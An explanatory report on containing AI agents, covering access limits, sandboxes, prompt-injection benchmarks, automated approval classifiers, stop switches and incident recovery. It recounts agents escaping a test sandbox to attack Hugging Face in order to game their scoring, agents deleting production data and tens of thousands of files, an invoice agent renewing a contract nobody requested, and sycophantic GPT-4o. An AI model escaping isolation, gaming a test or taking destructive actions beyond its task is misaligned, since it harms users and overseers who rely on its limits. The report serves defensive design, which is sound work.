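An assistant that sends one file per message would pass any check on message size, but the engine, which counts files across messages, would refuse the eleventh. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends keeping a running total like this for each session. But the email assistant starts a new session every morning, so if it sent one file a day, a total that resets each session would never reach the limit. A monthly total for each user would stop the leak on the eleventh day.

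A rule in the system prompt is not a permission in this sense, because if the model ignores the rule and calls the email tool, the tool will still send the message.

### Isolation

A list of permitted tools does little to limit an agent if one of those tools can do almost anything. An agent that can run commands on a computer could copy files, install software or contact a server without using any other tool. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests replacing free use of commands with a small set of fixed functions, deleting dangerous commands from the machine, or running the agent's code in a *sandbox*. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, often a virtual computer, that limits which files, programs and networks the code can reach.

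Network limits are particularly important for private data. If the sandbox can contact only two approved addresses, code that reads a confidential file has nowhere else to send it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a command line combined with unrestricted outgoing traffic can bypass higher-level controls. It also notes that an agent's harness, the software that calls its tools, does not necessarily isolate anything. A company that buys one still has to find out where the commands run and what that machine can reach.

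### Holding less data

An organisation can also reduce the damage by keeping sensitive data away from the model. In the words of the OWASP AI Exchange, "we cannot leak what isn't there in the first place". For the email assistant, this could mean moving old correspondence to an archive it can't read, hiding password-reset messages and deleting its notes after a month. The organisation can also keep sensitive data out of training data, since a model can repeat what it learned, and out of logs, which may otherwise hold copies of every private message the assistant handled.

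Data minimisation protects against leaks whatever their cause, even if the policy engine fails. It often reduces accuracy only slightly, because models tend to handle missing fields better than conventional programs do. When a task needs sensitive records, an engineer can mask parts of them, but removing names may not be enough, because locations, appointment times and visited websites may still identify a person. Data minimisation also doesn't prevent harmful actions that need no sensitive data, such as deleting a folder.

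### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data by planting instructions only if the model reads content the attacker controls, has access to sensitive data, and has a way to send that data out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack. The software developer Simon Willison named the combination the "lethal trifecta", and the OWASP AI Exchange uses it to analyse leaks from agents.

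Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, turns this into a design rule. An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes something or communicates externally

The last property covers more than sending data, so the rule also applies to an injected instruction to delete files. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

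Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which can satisfy the rule in three ways. It can read only messages from trusted senders (B and C). It can work in a test environment without real private data (A and C). Or it can read all messages but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (A and B).

All three designs stop the planted instruction, but limits on recipients or data also help against other causes. For example, an assistant that reads only trusted mail would still send contracts to an address an administrator had mistyped. Meta states that its rule is not enough to protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that an agent that follows it could still put false information in its answer.

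Memory is another weak point. An agent could read a malicious web page in one session, save a note about it, and open private files in the next. Each session might have only two of the properties, but the note would carry the attacker's text into the second. A designer would have to treat saved notes as untrusted input too.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research apply similar limits to the much larger problem of people losing control of AI systems. They recommend controlling three things:

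- The *deployment context* is the system's use together with the place where it is used. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army poses far less risk than one that selects targets for the same army.
- *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or an email account.
- *Permissions* are what it is authorised to do with them. An AI might have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts.

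For each affordance, an organisation should ask whether the task needs it, list every action it would make possible, and use permissions to block as many of the harmful actions as it can. Stix and colleagues would refuse some deployments, including direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the safeguards.

The argument for starting with limits on what a model can reach and do is that researchers don't yet know enough about the models themselves. Restricting systems based on their abilities and tendencies would require knowing which ones make an AI dangerous. Researchers disagree about which abilities matter, what smaller skills make them up and how much of each would be too much. Companies also measure them differently. One Anthropic threshold concerned whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind's concerned how much AI had accelerated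 AI progress. Several abilities could also be dangerous in combination even if each stays below its threshold. An organisation can decide whether a model needs an internet connection without settling these questions.

Stix and colleagues expect the approach to weaken over time, as competition pushes organisations to relax the limits. More capable systems may also persuade people to grant them more access, or get around the limits in ways nobody has foreseen.

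### Limits trained into the model

Developers can also try to train a model to use no more access than it needs and to leave everything else undisturbed. Researchers studied this before language models could use tools. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box, because its reward depends only on the box. A natural remedy is to subtract a penalty for side effects:

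total reward = task reward − β × side effects

The number β sets how cautious the agent should be. The hard part is measuring side effects without listing every vase in the world. Krakovna and colleagues proposed one measure in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). It compares the situations the agent can still reach with those it could have reached by doing nothing:

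side effects = (1/*N*) × Σₛ max(*R*₀(*s*) − *R*(*s*), 0)

Here *N* is the number of possible situations, *R*₀(*s*) measures how easily the agent could have reached situation *s* if it had done nothing, and *R*(*s*) measures how easily it can reach it now. The penalty for moving a chair is small because the agent can move it back, while the penalty for breaking the vase is large because the agent can no longer reach any situation with an intact vase.

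The choice of comparison can create new problems. For example, an agent might earn a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the result with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in that world. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step. They tested this in small grid worlds, where a program can list every situation, which nobody can do for a mailbox or a company network.

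A more recent approach is to train language models directly on least privilege. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) compared a model with a version trained this way, giving both the same written access rules. On tools like those used in training, the trained version's rate of safe task completion was 34 percentage points higher. On a benchmark with unfamiliar tools, the two versions' results were statistically indistinguishable under the default prompt, though one of the trained versions responded more strongly to an explicit instruction about privileges.

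A trained limit can improve a model's judgement in cases that no list of rules mentions, and in this study it also made the model better at its tasks. But the limit is part of the same model that may misunderstand a new tool, obey a planted instruction or contain a backdoor. A side-effect penalty has the same weakness once training ends, because only its effect on the model's weights remains. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore treats training as a "probabilistic" control and calls for fixed, external limits as well wherever the stakes are high.

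### What the tests found

Agents often misuse their access when nothing outside the model limits them. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four language models that managed their own use of privileges, with 500 attack cases per model in each setting. Attacks succeeded an average of 91% of the time against agents that chose one action at a time and 79% against agents that planned first. The attacks were carefully crafted, so everyday rates would be lower. The more capable models tended to do worse, apparently because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's.

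Checks outside the model can bring the success rate of attacks close to zero. *NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policies into automatic checks on tool calls. Its tests ran two language models on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. Without the checks, attacks succeeded 47% and 44% of the time with the two models on the banking tasks, and 71% and 59% of the time on the Slack tasks. With the checks, no malicious call that the benchmark counts went through in either set. In the travel tasks, one attack got through with one model and two with the other.

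A benchmark's method of counting successful attacks can make a limit look less effective than it is. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports 4,745 attacked runs under a policy that controls where information may flow. The AgentDojo benchmark counted 69 of them as successful attacks. In 23 of these, the agent attempted the malicious call but the policy blocked it. In the other 46, the agent recommended the attacker's business in its answer, which no check on tool calls could have prevented.

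Other results are weaker. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a fixed check before each action cut attack success from 98.3% to 43.6%. The studies used different tasks, attacks and rules, so their figures can't be used to rank the designs. They do show that a check doesn't guarantee protection, because it can stop only what its rules cover.

Limits also block legitimate work. In the same study, a version with a sandbox completed 48 of 54 normal tasks (89%) and refused the other six. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) derived each task's permissions from the user's request alone, before the agent had read anything else. This cut successful attacks by about 93%, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that those permissions didn't cover. The paper calculated these figures from recorded runs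 of a single model, assuming that an agent gives up after a refusal and doesn't look for another route.

Limits on what a model can do can block much more legitimate work during an attack. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tested a hand-written least-privilege policy on a group of cooperating agents. The policy let no unsafe action through, but when an attacker had hijacked one of the agents, it also blocked about 46% of legitimate work. In a similar set-up, adding a component that stopped the attack from spreading, by removing the attacker's false claims of approval, reduced wrongful blocking from 49% to 7%.

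A limit can help an agent under attack finish its job. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), crafted inputs led an unprotected agent to plan malicious tool calls 98% of the time, so it often neglected the user's task. With a policy, the agent received feedback that its call had failed and could try again, so it chose the correct tool more often than the unprotected agent.

Outside checks also catch ordinary mistakes. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested one on agents doing simulated customer-service tasks. The most common reason it blocked a call was a lack of proper authorisation (572 calls). In 338 of these, the agent was about to change something without the customer's confirmation, and in 268 it was acting on something the customer didn't own (some calls did both). In tests of agents under attack, 13% of the calls the check blocked used tools whose effects it couldn't predict, such as general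 commands. It blocked these automatically, which is safe but would make it a poor fit for an agent that writes software.

### What limits cost developers

Besides the failed tasks that benchmarks count, a company has to spend money building the limits and may lose customers who find the product too restricted. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team, about the risks of the agents they were building. Each developer drew a bow-tie diagram for a risk their team had tried to reduce.

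Twelve of the 35 developers said that reducing risk also reduced the agent's performance. "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is," one said. Several teams had accepted lower performance. Fifteen developers had made their agents more predictable by fixing some actions or responses in advance, and one had replaced a flexible agent with a predefined workflow. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers often make agents safer by making them less agentic.

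Even more developers, 22, mentioned engineering effort. Each new control adds to an already complicated system, and someone has to maintain it as attacks change. Ten said this work competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure.

Only nine developers described access controls on the agent's data or tools. Some gave the agent the same data permissions as its user. One team never let its agent combine a confidential sales database with Google Search, which is a practical way to keep private data away from a tool that could send it outside. Many teams put their policies in prompts, and one developer admitted that the resulting constraints were "not really constraints".

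The counts show how many people raised a subject, not how much a limit reduced usefulness. All the participants worked for one company and had experience of reducing such risks, so teams elsewhere may do less to reduce them. Even so, the interviews help explain why a principle that security engineers have accepted for decades is often missing from new agents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, isolation failed on a large scale at OpenAI. The company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to released products. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and the only network service they needed was an internal one for installing software packages. OpenAI also intended each agent to work alone.

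The agents got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of the site's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents that recognised the attack was outside their task refused to take part, while others carried on. Later that month, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

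Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

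METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, worked from data the company supplied, and relied heavily on AI agents they called "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI first said that the models were after the test's solutions, but it said this before it had finished investigating, so METR's account is still better evidence about motive.

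The design was weak because two boundaries, one between the agents and the internet and one between the agents themselves, depended on the same package service. The service was supposed to let agents get software without giving them internet access, but it was itself connected to the internet. All the agents used it, although METR understood that its makers had not designed it to keep users' activity separate. In Stix and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had granted an affordance for one purpose without ruling out the other actions it made possible.

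OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff decided the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service. Agents were back on the internet the same day, which suggests that fixing individual flaws was not enough and the design had to change. OpenAI has since built network controls intended to prevent any one compromised program or service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks on its own.

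OpenAI also found that restoring the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product, controls that act mostly on the model's behaviour, could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But the test had launched tens of thousands of agents, and any one that found a way out of the sandbox could share it with the rest. At that scale, a secure sandbox is important even if agents very rarely misbehave.

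In the UK AI Security Institute's test that summer, by contrast, OpenAI notes that the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no boundary had to fail.

### Harm within granted permissions

An agent can still do harm with the access it has, even if its limits are perfectly enforced. The OWASP AI Exchange acknowledges that authorisation rules "define what is permitted, not what is wise".

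OpenAI's guide for businesses gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and pays to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier is approved and the amount is below the limit, but the agent has committed the company to a contract that nobody requested. An employee would probably have checked first, and conventional software would have stopped because its rules didn't cover renewals.

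The same gap appeared in the tests of *NOMOS*. Planted instructions diverted payments, and the checks let these through because the account holder had paid the recipients before. In nine cases, an agent deleted material on an attacker's orders. Another agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, and the written policy did not forbid this. The benchmark's main score didn't count the diverted payments or the deletions.

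Narrower rules could stop some of these actions. For instance, engineers could require the payee of each payment to match the supplier on the invoice, and give the invoice agent no permission to renew anything. But they can write such rules only for situations they have thought of, and each rule may block a legitimate task.

For the actions that remain, OpenAI suggests asking what is the worst thing an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If the email assistant can send any file to the whole company at once, one mistake could expose every medical record in the mailbox to thousands of people. If each message is limited to one recipient and one attachment, and the user has to approve any messages beyond the first three, the same mistake could expose at most three files, each to one colleague, before the user is asked.

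## Detecting, stopping and recovering from unwanted behaviour

Limits on access cap the damage a misbehaving agent can do. The actual damage also depends on how fast the agent works, how soon somebody notices, and how much people can repair afterwards.

### Harm as a rate and a time

A rough formula for the harm from one episode is

harm = *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂) × *c* + *U*

Here *r* is the number of harmful actions per minute, *t*₁ is the time until somebody notices, and *t*₂ is the further time until the actions stop. *c* is the loss each action causes even if someone later reverses it, and *U* is the extra loss from whatever nobody can restore. The number of actions can't grow forever, because the agent eventually runs out of things it can reach.

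Suppose the email assistant wrongly deletes two messages a minute. The user notices after three hours and takes five minutes to disconnect it, by which time it has deleted 370 messages. An alarm that alerted the user after ten minutes would reduce this to 30. A limit of ten deletions an hour would have much the same effect, even if the user still took three hours to notice. If there is a backup, the remaining harm is mostly inconvenience, but a backup would not help if the assistant had forwarded the messages to a stranger.

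Two incidents in 2026 involved agents that worked too fast for anyone to step in.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file to send one request, and Railway's system deleted the live database in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

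Even someone watching the screen could hardly have stopped the deletion. A rate limit would not have helped either, because there was only one action. Preventing it would have required a control that acted beforehand, such as a person's approval, or one that delayed the effect.

Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's website already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but a request from a program took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletion requested by a program was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, so customers now have two days to notice a mistaken deletion and cancel it.

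The two accounts differ on the backups, partly because Crane wrote before the recovery and Abdelwahab wrote after it. Crane reported that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so the request had deleted them too, and PocketOS had fallen back on a copy three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. According to Abdelwahab, the request had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the database two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* says the data was restored "apparently in full".

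Little therefore seems to have been lost permanently, but the temporary loss was substantial. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The time taken to restore data matters as well as the time taken to stop the behaviour, and a longer restoration raises *c* in the formula.

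A delay on deleting a volume also protects only against that action. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer deleted data with a command inside the database and asked for the same recovery. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards covered deleting a whole volume.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

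In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted most of a project on a Windows computer. The evidence is weaker than for PocketOS because the developer's Reddit post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the details from the post. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror copy of the project. An existing script couldn't do this in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files.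 Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old copy, and the developer counted the other 48,218 as live files.

That is about 468 live files a second. A developer who noticed after ten seconds and took five more to stop the script would have lost about 7,000 files. The agent reported that it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

A rule that paused the script after 100 deletions would have acted within a fifth of a second. But the task required thousands of deletions, so the script would have paused even if nothing was wrong, and the developer might have told it to continue. Showing a count of the files before deleting them would have been more informative. A count that followed the junctions, as the script did, would have shown 55,550 files, though the copy accounted for only 7,332.

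The script also damaged the project's version history, which the program Git kept in the same folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Both agents worked too fast for a person to intervene, but PocketOS got its data back because its hosting provider had a copy that the agent's request did not destroy.

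### Automated checks

Only software can act in the moment between an agent's request and its effect. It can apply a fixed rule, such as a limit on deletions, or it can ask a second model to judge the request. Anthropic offers a check of the latter kind in Claude Code, called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it decides:

1. Actions that only read, and those the user's settings specifically allow, go ahead.
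2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can review and reverse them.
3. A *classifier*, a model that sorts requests into safe and dangerous, examines everything else, including commands and web requests. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first has flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

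The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might attempt a dangerous action: it is overeager, makes an honest mistake, follows a planted instruction, or is misaligned. The classifier can block the action in all four cases, although Anthropic tuned it mainly for the first two.

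The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests found a miss rate of 81%, partly because many risky changes were file edits that never reach the classifier.

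### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A check that catches 95% of the harmful actions raises 95 correct alarms. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless actions, it raises 999 false alarms. Only about 9% of the 1,094 alarms are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that set off an alarm, then

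P(harmful, given an alarm) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table applies this to the example and to Anthropic's measurements. The rate of harmful actions used in every row, 1 in 1,000, is an assumption, not a figure Anthropic published.

| Check | Harmful actions caught | False alarm rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 93% | 8.5% | 1% |
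| Both of Anthropic's stages | 83% | 0.4% | 17% |

Reducing false alarms usually raises the share of correct alarms (the last column) more than catching more harmful actions does. In the worked example, catching every harmful action would raise that share only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 16%. Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more harmful actions, as in Anthropic's second stage.

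False alarms do little harm if the software refuses the action and the agent finds another way. They do much more if a person has to respond to each one. Someone who has dismissed ten in a row has some reason to expect the eleventh to be false too.

### Approval fatigue

People stop paying attention to warnings that are nearly always wrong. tianpan.co's *The approval prompt nobody reads* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million browser warnings, in which users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Most of those warnings came from badly configured websites, not attacks. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimates that 85% to 99% of clinical alarms require no intervention.

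Coding agents have the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't prove users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests if only 1 in 1,000 were harmful.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

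Asking the testers to review the commands that the automated check let through would have helped very little. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check missed (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it caught (about 15%). The commands that the check missed were evidently harder for people to catch as well, so the check and the testers did not fail independently.

The experiment probably understates how careful people can be, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets customers run agents for longer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

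Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn permission checks off. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically. Most of these rules allowed either any command or programs that can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

### Approval by level of risk

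An organisation can reserve people's attention for the decisions that need it. On a personal blog, Ou describes three risk levels that companies commonly use. The examples below apply them to the email assistant.

| Level of risk | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low: the action only reads | Searching the mailbox | The software allows it and keeps a log |
| Medium: people can reverse it | Moving a message to another folder | The software allows it, and somebody reviews the log afterwards |
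| High: people can't reverse it, or it involves money or private data | Sending a medical file to a new address | A person has to approve it first |

The right risk level depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action. Deleting one message is a medium risk if the message stays in a recycle bin for 30 days, but emptying the bin is a high risk. Railway's 48-hour delay turned a high-risk action into a medium-risk one without giving anyone more requests to read.

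The levels work only if few actions reach the top one. Ou mentions a framework that aims to send 10% to 15% of decisions to a person. An agent that took 400 actions in a session would then ask a person 40 to 60 times. By about that many requests, Anthropic's testers had almost stopped catching anything.

Grouping small decisions into one larger decision may help people review them more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of requests for single actions. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. A plan is less useful if the agent departs from it, so software still has to compare each action with what the user approved.

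The confirmation must also come from a person. Crane suggests that anyone deleting a volume should have to type its name, or confirm by text message or email. But an agent can type the name too, and an assistant that reads the user's mail can answer a confirmation email. A message to a phone the agent can't access would be safer.

### Stop switches

A stop switch shortens *t*₂, the time between noticing a problem and ending it. It has to stop everything the agent has started, which is harder than stopping the model from producing more text. In the file deletion, the agent had launched a script that ran as a separate program, so closing the conversation might have left the script running. An effective switch also ends running programs, cancels queued messages and scheduled tasks, and withdraws the agent's credentials. Withdrawing credentials is particularly useful because other services will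 then refuse requests even from a copy of the agent that nobody knew about.

Software can operate the switch automatically. If the email assistant normally writes to no more than three new addresses a day, the software could suspend the assistant's sending rights when it reaches ten. An overnight leak would then reach at most ten new recipients, no matter when the user wakes up. A lower threshold would limit the harm further but would interrupt more legitimate work.

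Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself do damage. For example, an agent moving records between two databases may be stopped after deleting them from one but before writing them to the other. Engineers therefore need to decide before deployment what state the system should stop in, and test that the stop switch leaves it in that state.

When a model proves dangerous after release, a developer that offers it to many customers can restrict particular users, limit how often they use it, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down entirely. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave an early account of these options.

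They illustrate this with an invented company that raises the hourly limit on requests to its model. Users find that agents built on the model now work much better, and some use them for cyberattacks and political destabilisation. The company had drawn up a list in advance of customers whose work would be unsafe to interrupt, such as emergency services, and it restores the old limit for everyone else.

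Companies may hesitate to withdraw a model because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, doing so can damage their reputation and income, and less cautious competitors may gain from it. Deciding beforehand when to act makes delay harder to justify. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also calls for set thresholds, supported by continuous logging and monitoring.

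### Continuous validation

Some unwanted behaviour is too gradual or scattered to notice in a single action. *Continuous validation* means testing a deployed system at regular intervals and after every change, and comparing the results with earlier ones. The test set needs protection because an attacker who can edit the expected answers can make a damaged model pass, and a developer who trains on the questions can no longer tell whether a good score reflects real ability.

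A fixed set of tests works well for detecting changes in the system, such as a supplier's unannounced update, altered weights or a faulty edit to the system prompt. The tests have to go through the whole product, because sending them directly to the model would bypass the system prompt. Faults that affect few requests are harder to find. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a run of 300 tests has about a 91% chance of triggering it at least once (1 − 0.992³⁰⁰), but one bad answer in 300 may still look like normal variation.

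A fixed test set can't show that the world has changed. In the case of the law firm whose lapsed domain a stranger registered, the email assistant would still pass because the test's expected address would also be out of date. Detecting drift requires recent examples with newly checked answers. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends automated validation for this kind of staleness and for discriminatory bias.

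Validation, like testing before release, usually misses a backdoor. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary request in a million, a test set of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of containing it. Running the same set every night doesn't improve that chance. Once a backdoor has caused an incident, engineers can add the request that triggered it to the tests and check whether a replacement model has the same fault.

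### Explanations and notices

Explanations can help a reviewer find the reason for a wrong output. For a model that classifies X-rays, software can highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result, and a doctor may see that the model relied on a hospital's label instead of the lungs. An agent's written explanation is less dependable because it comes from the model that may have gone wrong. When Anthropic let its classifier read the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier became worse at detecting overeager actions.

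Notices tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, what it does badly and how to report a problem. Users who know this may check an answer before relying on it, and their complaints can reveal faults that tests missed. Neither explanations nor notices reduce what a model can do.

### Recovery in order

Once someone detects an incident, the order of the next steps matters. Suppose the email assistant has forwarded private messages to a stranger and deleted the originals.

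The administrator first contains the problem by withdrawing the assistant's right to send and delete mail, and does the same for any other assistant with the same model, prompt or memory. She doesn't need to know the cause to do this. She also saves the logs, the assistant's notes and the exact versions of the model and prompt, because cleaning up too soon could destroy the evidence.

Next, she restores the deleted messages from a backup, though nobody can retrieve the copies that the stranger received. How much mail is lost depends on how recent the backup is. If the organisation makes one every 24 hours, an incident at a random time loses 12 hours of new mail on average. Restoring the assistant itself needs more care, because the fault may have been there for weeks before the leak. If an attacker planted a false note in the assistant's memory on 1 March and the leak occurred on 20 March,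 restoring the memory from 19 March would bring the false note back.

The assistant stays disconnected while engineers look for the cause. They check recent changes and replay the recorded input with a different part removed each time. If the leak stops when they remove a particular email, that email probably contains a planted instruction. They also investigate why the controls failed. Railway's follow-up included the delay on deletion and a plan to show more clearly how much access a token gives.

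The assistant can return to service when it passes a test that reproduces the incident. It should start with few users or reduced permissions, since engineers may have found only one of several causes. If they have to go back to an older model, they also need the prompt, tools and settings that worked with it. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends versioning code, configuration, training data and models together.

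Much of this depends on work done beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues put preparation before monitoring, correction and recovery in their process. It includes deciding who has the authority to restrict a model and what customers will use in its place.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o's update

OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how long this can take, even for a company that controls every copy of its model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's later account.

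| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | It concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | It began to restore the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The restoration was complete for free users, with paid users to follow |

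OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to notice the problem, and about two more to complete the restoration. It first introduced a new system prompt, which reduced the bad behaviour within hours. It then replaced the model, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. In the formula, the prompt lowered *r* while the rollback was still under way.

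The release reached everyone in about a day. If OpenAI had limited it to 5% of users until the Sunday, about a twentieth as many people would have used the faulty version by then. But a slower release helps only if the company's measurements during it can detect the problem, and OpenAI's earlier trial with a small group of users had not revealed it.

Rolling back the model did not undo its effects, such as the consequences of any impulsive decisions users had made on its advice. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also admitted that it had not described the changes in enough detail in its release notes, which would have made it harder for users to connect odd answers with the update.

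### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the update because it controlled the servers that ran GPT-4o. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers and share copies. The developer can take down the original file and publish a corrected version, but it can't make people stop using the old one. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposals because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a closed model.

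An organisation that uses an open model can still disconnect it, limit its permissions or replace it. It can also keep an older version to go back to for as long as it likes, whereas the supplier of a hosted model may withdraw one. But nobody can correct every copy at once. If a model has abilities that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, the developer's last chance to control them is when it decides whether to publish the weights.

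### Duties to report incidents

Some organisations must also report an incident to the authorities while they are still dealing with it. The EU's AI Act requires the providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for these companies to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

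- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

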